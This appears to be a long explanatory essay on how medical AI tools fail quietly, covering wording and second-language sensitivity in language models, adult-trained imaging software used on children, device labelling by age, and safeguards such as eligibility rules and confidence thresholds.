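A model that changes its advice when the wording changes is less worrying if doctors do the same. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 36 medical students and four models the same three questions about 800 texts. They varied gender, tone and format, but did not test typing errors or second-language English. The models had to answer yes or no, so they could not hedge. The models almost never recommended self-care and nearly always recommended a test or referral, so their average advice had little room to move in either direction.

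The paper concludes that tone affected the models more than the students, but its measure, mutual information, is poorly suited to such one-sided answers. Mutual information is how much the answer to one version helps predict the answer to the other, and it is low for anyone who nearly always answers the same way. For example, a model that recommended self-care for 2% of patients and never changed an answer would have mutual information of 0.14 bits. A student who recommended self-care for 40% and changed one answer in five would have 0.26 bits, and so would appear more stable.

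By contrast, when the students read AI-written summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended self-care over 30% more often, while the models' average advice hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or played down something important, in which case a model's stable answer is not necessarily safer.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a better comparison by the same group, used ten practising physicians and five models. For each case, the researchers took the majority view of three physicians on the original text as the correct answer. They then made some messages slightly more emotional or hesitant, and changed or removed the patient's gender in others.

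On the original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. To check that the rewrites had not changed the medical meaning, the researchers also analyzed just the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. In these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points when the text changed, Llama-3.3-70B's by 3.5 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13. The accuracy of MedGemma-27B, a medical model, fell by only 1.3 points, but it was the lowest to begin with.

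As expected, the physicians' accuracy barely changed on those cases, because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians gave consistent answers. In the full set, physicians were right about tests and referrals 92% of the time on the original texts and 85% on the emotional ones, but the mix of cases also differed, so tone may not explain the whole gap. The study does show that models changed their advice in cases where physicians had no reason to.

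These models also had to answer yes or no, so every changed answer came without a warning. They tended to recommend more care than the physicians thought necessary, and altered wording often strengthened this tendency. The first MIT study, which used other models and let them reply freely, found the opposite shift. But some rewrites made Qwen2.5-32B miss more of the care that patients needed, and *The Medium is the Message* warns against assuming that a given change will always move the advice in the same direction. A hospital therefore can't correct the problem by making the tool a little more cautious.

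### Second-language English

None of these three studies rewrote the grammar as a second-language speaker might. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, did so with software that imitates the English of beginners with eight different first languages, from Arabic to Spanish. They also added typing errors at three levels. Their six benchmarks were general, not medical. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, averaged over the eight languages:

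| Model | Standard English | Second-language English | Heavy typing errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86 | 70 | 81 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 | 67 | 77 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 | 56 | 63 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69 | 49 | 50 | 42 |

Second-language English hurt all four models more than heavy typing errors did, though only slightly more for Llama-3-8B. The two together were worse than either alone. Llama-3-8B lost 21 and 19 points from the separate changes but 27, not 40, from both combined, presumably because either change alone was enough to make it fail some of the same questions. On a different benchmark, which tests instruction following, typing errors hurt every model more.

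Liu and colleagues counted right and wrong answers but did not measure hedging. A wrong choice on a multiple-choice test is normally quiet. The test also didn't ask for treatment recommendations, so there was no advice that could shift in either direction.

These losses are probably larger than a hospital would see. The researchers chose beginner-level English partly to make the effect as large as possible, and few doctors who write notes in English are beginners. Simplifying a technical question to that level may also remove information needed to answer it. It would be useful to give the same questions to fluent human readers, because a question nobody can understand is not a fair test of a model.

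Dialects raise a similar problem. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B diagnosed 80% of cases correctly in standard English, 65% in Nigerian Pidgin and 60% in English influenced by Yoruba. It diagnosed one healthy patient with pneumonia in both non-standard versions. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 20 cases, in which a 15-point fall would be three patients.

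### Why some models seem robust

Other tests found much smaller effects. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) reports 270 tests of a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical model. The changes to the input text were typing errors, deleted words and homophones (such as "heel" for "heal"). Performance improved in 38 tests and fell by less than 5% in another 113, so the models were stable or better in 56% of tests. It fell by more than half in 15 tests. Deleting words did the most harm, which makes sense because it removes information.

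The tasks are a better explanation for the difference from the MIT results than the size of the changes. Two of Joshi's three tasks were to judge the sentiment of a tweet and to assign a medical abstract to a broad disease category. An abstract usually contains several clues to its subject, so a model can misread a few words and still choose the right category, but the decision whether a patient should stay at home may depend on a single "not". The size of the changes does not explain the difference, because Joshi's mildest level of typing errors was 10%, compared with 3% of letters at MIT.

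Joshi scored answers in the third task, questions about medical notes, mainly by how many words they shared with a reference answer, so an answer that lost the word "not" would keep nearly the same score. Average accuracy can also hide changes to individual answers. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and after a change in wording it gets ten of those wrong and eight of the others right. Accuracy falls only to 78%, which Joshi would class as stable, but 18 patients have received a different answer.

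A higher score can be misleading. One of Joshi's abstracts was about gallbladder cancer, but its official category was digestive disease. The model reasonably chose the cancer category. When the researchers garbled words such as "carcinoma", the model failed to recognise the cancer and switched to the official answer, which was counted as correct.

When a rewrite changes the grammar, how far it departs from standard English seems to matter. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) found an average drop of only 1.4 points when they replaced medical terms with everyday language, compared with 7.2 points when the prompt contained false health claims. Everyday wording is common in models' training text, while beginner-level grammar is probably much rarer.

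Newer and larger models may be more robust, but the evidence is mixed. Tests in other languages support the idea. *HealMed* (2026) compared 14 models in nine languages and found that the strongest proprietary models were generally more stable, though it warns that poor translations can make a model look worse than it is. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), judges classed 5% of answers from small, locally run models as harmful in English and 38% in Hausa, a West African language. The one frontier model tested gave no harmful answers in either language.

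But size made no detectable difference among the models that Singh and colleagues tested, the largest of which had 24 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 also lost about 15 points on second-language English, more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5.2 is now a generation behind OpenAI's latest models, and the physician comparison used the even older GPT-4o. Today's best models could well do better, but somebody needs to test them on the same texts.

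### Notes by clinicians

Most of these tests use patient messages, exam cases or text that software altered to imitate non-native English, rather than notes by clinicians who are non-native speakers. Such notes could cause fewer errors than a beginner's English, because clinicians know the medical terms and repeat set phrases. But notes are terse, and a single verb may be the only evidence that a patient has stopped taking a drug.

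Even ordinary clinical notes often contain misspellings, slang, ungrammatical wording and ambiguous language, according to *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025). Local writing habits can also affect how well a program works. In *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, a program for detecting abbreviations had an F-score of 0.95 on cardiology notes but only 0.85 on general medicine notes, probably because those included abbreviations that were new to it.

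Researchers have started to test language models on real notes from more countries. *The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes* used 56 notes from eight university hospitals in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Italy. Six of the hospitals supplied their notes in English. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) used health records from South Asia.

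A hospital most needs to know how accurate a model is on real notes, but that figure does not measure the effect of the English. Comparing accuracy between hospitals cannot isolate this effect either, because hospitals also differ in their patients, abbreviations and record systems. Measuring the effect of the wording requires two versions of the same note. No published test seems to pair real notes by non-native speakers with standard-English versions and count how often a model's answer changes.

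### Why the error is hard to see

A language model's output usually looks the same whether the input was clear or not. If a model summarises "Takes warfarin until last month" as "Current medication: warfarin", it replaces an odd phrase with a normal one. A doctor who reads only the summary never sees the odd phrase, which was the only clue that something might be wrong.

Even a doctor who opens the original note has no standard-English version to compare it with, so can't tell what the model would have answered if the note had said "took". The doctor might notice the mistake about warfarin, but would find it much harder to trace a mistaken judgement about, say, whether a patient needs a scan to a verb in the note.

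If many clinicians at a hospital share a first language, the same phrase may appear in hundreds of notes. The model can then repeat its error in each one, leaving staff few cases without the error to compare. Tests on unfamiliar cases showed that the model's confidence is not a reliable warning either. Some researchers instead use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) cautions that a probe with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80 is not good enough for monitoring answers to patients.

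### The paired-rewrite test

A hospital can expose these errors by creating the missing comparison:

1. Collect a sample of real notes, for example 200, from clinicians who write non-standard English.
2. Ask a clinician who knows the local usage to rewrite each note in standard English, checking with the author where the meaning is unclear. A second clinician confirms that the facts match.
3. Give the model each version in a separate session, with the same question. Run the standard version twice to find out how often the answer changes by chance.
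4. Ask doctors who don't know which version produced which answer to judge whether each is right, whether it recommends more or less care, and whether it contains a warning.

Suppose the model's answer changes for 10 of the 200 notes when the standard version is run twice, and for 24 when the second run uses the original instead. The wording then accounts for roughly 14 changes, or 7% of notes. Suppose also that the model is right only with the standard version for 15 of those 24 notes, right only with the original for 5, and wrong both times for 4. Its accuracy is then 5 percentage points lower with the original notes. If wording had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. If 3 of the 15 wrong answers on original notes came with a warning or a question, the other 12 are quiet failures.

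Doctors should also answer the question from the original notes. If they make mistakes on the same notes as the model, those notes are ambiguous, and the hospital should ask the writers to word them differently. If the doctors read them correctly, the problem is in the model.

Having a language model write the standard versions saves time and may also improve the answers. Singh and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore the patient's way of speaking closed only 14% of the accuracy gap, whereas having it rewrite the account as a clinical note before answering closed about half. But the rewrites sometimes included plausible details that the patient never mentioned. In a test, such a detail would make the two versions differ in their facts, and in routine use it would be another quiet error.

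## Models trained on adults and used on children

A model trained on adults can make errors on a child's record even when the record is in the right format and in standard English. The same heart rate or X-ray shadow can mean something different in a small, growing body, so converting units or rewriting the text won't fix the problem.

### A heart rate of 80

Normal heart rates fall with age. *Arrhythmias Occurring in Children during HEMS Intervention*, a study of children treated by helicopter crews, gives normal ranges of 120 to 160 beats a minute for newborns, 60 to 110 from age two to ten, and 60 to 100 for older children and adults. Drago and Battipaglia, in *74th Congress of the Italian Society of Pediatrics* (2018), classify a rate below 100 as slow up to the age of three. International guidelines recommend chest compressions if a newborn's rate is still below 60 after 30 seconds of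 effective ventilation (*Neonatal resuscitation for bradycardia (HR < 60 bpm)*).

Suppose a ward's monitoring software applies the adult limits of 60 and 100 to three newborns:

| Newborn's heart rate | By adult limits | By newborn standards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | Too fast | Normal | False alarm |
| 80 | Normal | Too slow | No alarm |
| 58 | Slightly slow | Possible emergency | Alarm, but with too little urgency |

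Adult heart rate limits fail loudly when they set off false alarms for nearly every healthy newborn. A nurse who checks a few of these babies will soon realise that the limits are wrong. The limits fail quietly when a newborn has a heart rate of 80. The baby may need help urgently, but the screen shows "normal", as it would for a resting adult.

A risk model can make the same mistake. Suppose a model has learned from adults that a faster heart means more danger:

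$$\text{log-odds} = -6 + 0.04 \times \text{heart rate}$$

The model gives the healthy newborn with a heart rate of 140 a risk of 40%. It gives the newborn with a heart rate of 80 a risk of 6%, close to the 4% it gives a healthy adult with a heart rate of 70. It ranks the two babies backwards, as the intensive-care models of Ulmer and colleagues tended to do with newborns.

Adding the patient's age as an input doesn't necessarily help. Among adults, the risk of dying rises with age, so a simple model trained on them will extend that trend down to age zero and give every baby a lower risk. The model would then raise fewer false alarms but miss more emergencies.

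A better approach is to convert each heart rate into a percentile for the child's age. *Distribution of Pediatric Vital Signs in the Emergency Department* (Bae, Kim and Lee, 2020) provides charts for this, based on about 1.45 million readings in Korea. But what counts as normal also depends on where the readings come from. In *Pediatric Vital Sign Distribution Derived From a Multi-Centered Emergency Department Database*, the median heart rate of infants was 9 to 16 beats per minute higher than in an earlier study. Published limits also sometimes disagree. A two-year-old's rate of 90 is normal by the helicopter study's range but slow by the Italian definition. A rate of 130 at the same age is normal on many charts for awake toddlers but above the helicopter study's limit of 110.

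### Bodies, diseases and doses

Anatomy causes similar problems on scans. On an X-ray, an infant's lungs look more triangular than an adult's, the diaphragm is higher, and the heart takes up more of the chest. The thymus, a gland that shrinks with age, can cast a large shadow that looks like disease to someone used to reading adult scans. Growing vertebrae can be slightly wedge-shaped, a shape that might suggest a fracture in an adult. Small children also move, and they can't hold their breath when asked.

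Children also have a different mix of diseases from adults. Lung infections are common in children, while nodules caused by cancer are much rarer than in adults. When a finding is rare, most alerts for it can be false even if the tool is accurate. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022), software for chest X-rays found 15 of the 16 images with nodules and correctly cleared 96.6% of the rest, but only about one in six of its nodule alerts was right.

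Drug doses depend on weight, so a small error in the record is more dangerous. A typical single dose of paracetamol is 15 mg per kilogram, or 180 mg for a toddler who weighs 12 kg. If the weight is missing and the software fills in an adult average of 80 kg, it will recommend 1,200 mg, and a pharmacist will probably notice. If someone instead enters the toddler's weight in pounds, the software reads it as 26 kg and recommends 390 mg. That is more than twice the right dose, but both the weight and the dose would be normal for an eight-year-old. A range check would catch this error only if it compared the weight with the child's age.

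### The imaging studies

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that ran adult-trained models on children's scans without retraining. All but two reported worse performance than in adults, and children aged two and under had the worst results.

Many of the studies tested only children and took the adult figure from an earlier paper or from the manufacturer, so the children also came from a different hospital. The change of hospital may explain part of the gap between children and adults, because most imaging models lose some accuracy at a new hospital even when the patients are adults. The trend with age is more convincing, because several studies found that tools did worse on babies than on teenagers at the same hospital.

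### Missed nodules and fractures

Performance fell most in tools that search a scan for something small. In one study from the review, Hardie and colleagues tested two systems for detecting lung nodules on CT scans of 59 children aged 4 to 17 with known or suspected cancer. They set both systems to allow two false marks per scan.

| System | Nodules found in adults | Nodules found in children |
|---|---|---|
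| MONAI (deep learning) | 95.5% | 53.1% |
| FlyerScan (hand-designed features) | 83.9% | 68.4% |

MONAI missed fewer nodules than FlyerScan in adults but more in children. Out of 100 nodules, MONAI would miss about 5 in adults and FlyerScan 16, but in children MONAI would miss 47 and FlyerScan 32. A children's hospital that chose between them on the adult results would therefore choose the system that misses more nodules in children.

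Hardie and colleagues attributed the fall to size, since the children's nodules averaged 5.4 mm across and the adults' 11.0 mm. Salman and colleagues, also in the review, found the same with a commercial Siemens product. On scans of 30 patients aged 12 to 18, the software found 39% of all nodules when the scan slices were 1 mm thick. When the researchers left out nodules smaller than the software was designed to find, the figure rose to 68%. So part of the problem is that the tools are poor at finding small nodules in anyone, and children have more of them.

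Radiologists often use less radiation on children, which may make the software miss more nodules. AuntMinnie's *Caution needed when using LDCT with CAD systems for kids* reports that in a follow-up by Hardie's team on 73 patients, adult-trained systems detected fewer nodules on low-dose scans, especially nodules under 5 mm. Salman and colleagues found no such effect when they simulated lower doses, but their software was already missing about three-quarters of the nodules, so its detection rate had little room to fall.

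SpineAnalyzer, a program for finding spine fractures, did even worse. It has a reported sensitivity of up to 94% in adults, but in 137 children, most with suspected weak bones, its sensitivity was 18% and its specificity 97%. A tool with these figures rarely raises a false alarm, so a clinician could use it for months without seeing an obvious mistake.

All of these misses are quiet, because a scan with a missed nodule looks the same on the screen as one with no nodules.

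A miss by triage software can be even harder to notice. The software moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, so if it misses a bleed in a child's brain, it leaves that scan where it was. The radiologist who eventually reads the scan may not know that it should have come sooner. The American College of Radiology warned in 2022 that adult-trained triage tools could delay the reading of important findings in children, but Laborie and colleagues found no published study that had measured this.

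### Organ outlines

Other tools draw the outline of an organ, for example so that doctors can keep radiation away from it. Researchers usually score them with the Dice score, which measures how far the tool's outline (A) overlaps with an expert's (B):

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the expert marks 100 pixels, the tool marks 80, and they share 60, the score is 120/180, or 0.67. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. These are the main results in the review:

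| Task | Adults | Children, adult-trained model | Children, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs on X-ray, under age 2 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Seven organs on CT, ages 0–2 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.07–0.65 | 0.78–0.97 (all ages) |
| Eleven organs on CT, ages 0–16 | 0.81 | 0.73 | Above 0.8 for most organs |
| Stroke damage on MRI, ages 1–4 | 0.79 | 0.57 | Not tested |
| Whole brain on MRI, ages 2–4 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

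The review's claim that "all but two" models got worse seems slightly overstated. It appears to include the brain model in the last row, which did better on children than on adults, although the two groups came from different datasets.

Small organs also get lower Dice scores for the same mistake. If a tool draws a box-shaped organ 1 mm too far left, the score is 0.95 for an organ 20 mm wide but 0.80 for one 5 mm wide. This may explain part of the 40% to 49% fall in scores for children's adrenal glands in the eleven-organ study. It can't explain a score of 0.07, which means the tool hardly found the organ.

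A reader can often see a bad outline because the software draws it on top of the scan. In children, one commercial tool produced outlines that missed the ends of the kidneys, an error obvious to anyone who scrolls through the images. The same tool often left out the lower end of the oesophagus, which is easier to overlook because the part it did outline could be correct. The outlines may become more useful on average as scores improve from 0.07 to 0.73, but also more believable when they are wrong.

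The outline is a safeguard only if someone looks at it. Some software reports only the organ's volume, which it calculates from the outline. A radiologist who reads that a child's spleen measures 90 ml can't tell from that number that the software has missed a third of the spleen.

### Chest X-rays in the first years of life

Shin, Son and colleagues tested Lunit INSIGHT, a commercial product that its maker intends for patients aged 19 or over, on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients aged up to 18 at a hospital in South Korea. According to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, the developers trained the software on 262,445 X-rays of adults. The software scores each type of finding from 0 to 100% and displays those above an operating point of 15%.

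The software was right about 87.5% of the images. The researchers then set aside its findings of enlarged hearts, because adults and babies need different limits for heart size. That left 238 images with a wrong result, and 81.5% of these came from children aged two or under, who made up a third of the sample. By these counts, the software was wrong on about 26% of images from the youngest group and 3% of images from older children.

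Of the 238 errors, 118 were false alarms. In one, the software gave a four-month-old girl's normal thymus an abnormality score of 88%. A paediatric radiologist would recognise the thymus at once, but a junior doctor might prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia. In the other 120 errors, the software missed a real abnormality or mistook it for something else. It marked nothing in 91 of those images.

The software may have missed more abnormalities than this, because the radiologist who decided the correct answers could see its results while doing so and might have overlooked some of the same ones.

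### A high AUROC and a missed collapsed lung

In a later study at the same hospital, *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points*, Shin, Han and colleagues asked whether 15% was the right operating point for children. Of 7,357 X-rays from 2021, they used those from March to August to choose new operating points and those from September to November to test them.

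The software at first seemed to need little change. On the March to August images, its AUROC was 0.973 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), 0.985 for nodules, and 0.996 for both fluid around the lung and pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse). At 15%, it found 94.8% of the pneumothoraces.

In children aged two and under, however, it found only half. Lowering the operating point to 3% solved this in the images the researchers used to choose it, but much less so in the later ones:

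| Pneumothorax, age two and under | Operating point of 15% | Operating point of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| March–August: sensitivity | 50% (4 of 8) | 100% (8 of 8) |
| March–August: specificity | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| September–November: sensitivity | 40% (2 of 5) | 60% (3 of 5) |
| September–November: specificity | 99.7% | 96.9% |

The study gives only percentages, so these case numbers are inferred from them. Laborie and colleagues describe the result as a rise from 50% to 60%, but those two figures come from different periods. With only eight cases in the first period and five in the second, none of these sensitivities is precise. The later images are the fairer test, and on those the new operating point identified one more affected baby.

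The problem was hard to see in the overall figures partly because few of the cases were babies. The average age of the children with a pneumothorax was 15.7 years in the first period, so the AUROC of 0.996 mostly reflects performance on teenagers. Only 8 of the 192 cases were aged two or under. If the software had missed all eight, it would still have found 93% of all cases.

But the AUROC was high even for the youngest group alone, at 0.978, because it ignores the operating point. At 3%, all eight babies with a pneumothorax were above the line and 94.3% of the images without one were below it. Each of the eight therefore scored higher than at least 94.3% of the images without a pneumothorax. Four of the eight were also above 15%, and so scored higher than at least 99.8% of them. The AUROC is the average of these shares over the eight babies, so it had to be at least

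$$\frac{4 \times 0.943 + 4 \times 0.998}{8} = 0.97$$

The software had ranked the other four babies well above most healthy ones, but their scores were between 3% and 15%, so it showed the doctor nothing, just as it would for a child with healthy lungs.

A lower operating point would also cause more false alarms. Among the roughly 1,850 images of young children without a pneumothorax in the first period, the number of false alarms would rise from about 4 to 106. That is roughly 25 extra false alarms for each extra pneumothorax found, compared with about 38 in the second period. Many hospitals would accept this because a radiologist who is going to look at the image anyway can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but a clinic without a radiologist might have to send all 25 children elsewhere.

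Age may not be the whole explanation. The software also missed 4 of 20 pneumothoraces on X-rays from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill or too small to move. These four misses could well be in the same four babies. If so, the study can't separate the effect of age from that of the machine.

Factory settings can be wrong for other groups of patients too. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* found that adjusting the operating point raised sensitivity for fluid around the lung in outpatients from 46.8% to 87.2%. According to the paper, manufacturers often don't let hospitals change this setting.

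### Healthy children with "enlarged" hearts

Radiologists judge heart size on an X-ray by dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest. The upper limit of normal is about 50% in adults and 60% in newborns, so a model that has learned the adult limit will label many healthy newborns' hearts as enlarged.

*Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on four public sets of adult X-rays to detect enlarged hearts, then tested them on healthy children. False alarms were most common in children under two. They became steadily rarer with age, even after the researchers corrected for differences in image contrast, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, by Lu, Hua and Erdman, reports that the error rate in an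 earlier version of the work was as high as 50% in children under two.

Such a false alarm is quiet at first, but a doctor who takes it seriously will order an ultrasound of the heart, which will show that the child is healthy. This is expensive and frightening for the parents, but after a few cases the hospital will know that the tool has a problem. If the tool misses a diseased heart, nobody orders the ultrasound. Hospitals are therefore likely to discover a tool's false alarms in children long before its misses. The Cincinnati experiment couldn't count misses either, because it tested only healthy children.

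Using the adult limit on newborns produces only false alarms, since any heart wider than 60% of the chest is also wider than 50%. A model trained on examples can be less predictable. In *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma, a small Google language model that can read images. One X-ray showed an infant's heart with a large amount of fluid around it, which made its outline huge and round. MedGemma reported a normal heart size and clear lungs.

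That sentence appears in many reports on healthy patients, so a doctor who hadn't looked at the image would have no reason to question it. In another child, MedGemma identified an object stuck in the oesophagus on an image taken with the child upright. On an image taken with the child lying down, it missed the object and listed several findings that were not there.

These are selected cases, so they don't show how often the model fails. Age isn't the only cause of failure, since MedGemma also failed to name tuberculosis in an adult with classic signs. On 200 benchmark cases, it had answered 84% of questions correctly, compared with 77% for the best of three trainee radiologists. A larger, newer model might have recognised the infant's heart, but a good benchmark score alone wouldn't show that it could.

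### Tools that worked in children

One of the two exceptions in the review is AI-Thyroid, which estimates whether a thyroid lump is cancerous. Ha and colleagues (2025) tested it on 128 young patients in South Korea and the United States. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, about the same as in adults. The patients' average age was 15.5, and a teenager's thyroid is probably much like an adult's.

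But a tool trained on adults can still do worse on patients who are nearly adults. Another thyroid tool, from Duke University, detected cancer as well in patients with a median age of 17.5 as it did in adults, but its specificity fell from 52% to 36%.

The other exception is a commercial tool that outlines organs in the head and neck for radiotherapy. Chen and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in its performance between adults and children, some as young as one. The patient's position mattered far more. When patients lay face down or with the head turned, some Dice scores fell to between 0 and 0.1, regardless of age. The study included only 26 children, so it could have missed a modest effect of age.

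Models trained on adults worked well on older children in several other studies. The Korean X-ray software was correct on 96.9% of images when enlarged hearts and children aged two or under were excluded, close to the 97% to 99% that its maker reports for adults. A model trained on adults scored 0.98 at outlining the lungs of patients aged 11 to 17, and one trained on children scored 0.97. A blanket "not for children" warning would therefore block a tool for many teenagers it could help. However, a hospital that tested the tool mainly on teenagers might wrongly clear it for babies.

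Training on children helps most where the adult model is worst. In the lung-outlining study with the score of 0.37, adapting the model raised the score by 0.49 for children under two, 0.09 for those aged 2 to 10 and less than 0.01 for teenagers. In the seven-organ study, a model trained on both adults and children did as well on children as one trained only on children, and was still as good on adults. Retraining the brain model on children alone lowered its score on adults from 0.715 to 0.698. Including adults in the retraining reduced the drop to about 0.01.

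### What the label says about age

To find out whether a tool is suitable for children, a hospital would naturally start with its label. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined the 952 AI devices that the US regulator, the FDA, had on its list in November 2024. Only 42 gave a specific age range that included children under 18, and five devices were for children alone. Another 102 had a general label such as "all ages". The labels of 565 devices, about 60%, didn't mention age.

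Even a label that includes children doesn't mean that anyone has tested the device on them. Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 149 devices labelled for children, a higher number because they included general labels. The approval documents showed the following:

| Patients in the validation data | Devices |
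|---|---|
| Included children | 28 (19%) |
| Adults only | 22 (15%) |
| Not stated | 99 (66%) |

Some of the 99 devices may have had good tests on children that the documents leave out. Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children* says that only one in five devices used children's data, but the documents show only that this was reported for one in five. The difference may not matter much to a doctor deciding whether to trust a result.

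The same article gives some reasons for the shortage. Children are a small market and are mostly healthy, and research on them costs more and needs more approvals. Developers who rely on public data also find few children in it. In the Cincinnati project, researchers reviewed 203 public sets of medical images. Where they could determine ages, 6,026 of 512,608 patients (1.2%) were children, although children have about 4% of the imaging examinations in the United States. The sets had one child's image for every 6 adult images in ultrasound, every 128 in X-ray, and every 317 in CT.

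A third of those datasets had no ages, and ages can disappear when researchers combine datasets. Lu and colleagues found eight combined datasets whose sources had recorded ages, and all eight had dropped them. A supposedly adult dataset may also contain children. *Prevention is better than cure* (2023) found 107 X-rays of children in a training set from which the creators had meant to remove them. In the same data, 68% of the images had no usable age, and some recorded ages were zero or far above 100. Developers can't use data like these to report a tool's accuracy by age, and software that checks a patient's age before running a model depends on the same age field.

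## Detecting an unfamiliar patient before the prediction is shown

A hospital that uses a model built for adults needs software that identifies unsuitable patients before anyone sees a score. The four common safeguards, from simplest to most complex, are an eligibility rule, a confidence threshold, a measure of distance to the training data, and a second model that has learned what ordinary records look like.

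### Eligibility rules

An eligibility rule compares a field in the record with a fixed limit. For example, a tool built on data from adults might show no score if the patient is under 18. The rule needs no training data, and a nurse can understand the message it produces.

A rule that withholds the score if the patient is under 18 can fail when the age field is blank. In pandas, a popular Python library for handling tables, checking whether a missing number is under 18 returns "false", so the software treats the patient as an adult and shows the score. Changing the rule to "show the score only if the age is 18 or over" solves this, because that comparison is also false for a blank, and the tool then withholds the score. But if the pipeline fills in missing values before it applies the rule, it may assign an age of 63 to a two-year-old with no recorded age, who would then pass either version.

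If the software withholds the score whenever the age is blank, it will sometimes do so for an adult, such as an unidentified, unconscious patient. The software could let a nurse confirm with one click that the patient is an adult.

An age limit of 18 is also crude, because some of the models Laborie and colleagues reviewed were trained on adults but work well on teenagers. A hospital that has tested its tool on older children could reasonably set a lower limit.

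Developers can also turn the exclusion criteria of the study that produced the model into rules, but this doesn't work for every criterion. Zadorozhny and colleagues worked with a model that predicts whether patients will die or return to intensive care after leaving it, and the familiar patients were those on their last day in the unit. Doctors often can't be sure in advance which day that will be, so developers can't use a field in the record to exclude everyone else. They also can't write a rule for a disease that doesn't exist yet, as COVID-19 didn't when many of today's hospital models were built.

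### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

A tool that abstains when its confidence is low needs a threshold. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) describes one way to choose it. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and each abstention a smaller penalty, α. The tool should show an answer only if the chance that it is wrong is below α. If α is 0.2, the tool should abstain when its confidence is below 80%, assuming its confidence is well calibrated.

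A threshold misses every error the model makes with high confidence, and confidence often stays high on unfamiliar patients. The risk-coverage curve shows how much this matters. Coverage is the share of cases that the tool answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a tool answers ten cases, which we rank from the most to the least confident:

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage if the tool stops here | Risk |
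|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 98% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 97% | Wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 95% | Right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 92% | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 88% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 84% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 75% | Right | 80% | 13% |
| 9 | 62% | Wrong | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 55% | Right | 100% | 20% |

With a threshold of 80%, the tool answers seven of the ten cases and gets one wrong, at rank 3. That error is a quiet failure. The tool withholds one wrong answer and two right ones. To withhold the error at rank 3 as well, the hospital would need a threshold above 97%, and the tool would then answer only two of the ten cases.

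The area under this curve, AURC, is roughly the average of the last column, which is 16% here. Lower is better. An uninformative confidence score would give an AURC of about 20%, the tool's overall error rate, so this score helps only a little. The AURC would have been 3% if the two wrong answers had been at the bottom of the ranking and 49% if they had been at the top. It therefore depends on both how often the tool is wrong and how well its confidence identifies the errors. It counts all errors equally, whether a missed cancer or a needless biopsy.

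### Nine confidence scores on four imaging tasks

In 2023, Bungert and colleagues used AURC to compare nine confidence scores on four kinds of medical image. The simplest score was the highest probability in the model's output. Others came from running the model many times with parts of it randomly switched off, or from training it to estimate its own reliability. The table gives the simplest score's AURC on familiar images and after one kind of shift, then the best AURC of any of the nine scores after the same shift.

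| Images | Shift | Familiar images, simplest score | After the shift, simplest score | After the shift, best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Another source of X-rays | 15.3% | 23.1% | 22.1% |
| Skin lesions | Lesion types absent from training | 0.5% | 49.3% | 45.5% |
| Cells under a microscope | New batches of images | 13.3% | 32.4% | 31.8% |
| Lung nodules on CT | Nodule types absent from training | 6.7% | 12.1% | 11.5% |

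The skin-lesion model classified lesions as benign or malignant, so random guessing with random confidence would have an AURC of about 50%. On unfamiliar lesion types, none of the nine scores had a much better AURC. Some of the new benign lesions had the rough skin and irregular shapes of the malignant lesions in the training data, so the model could classify them as malignant with high confidence.

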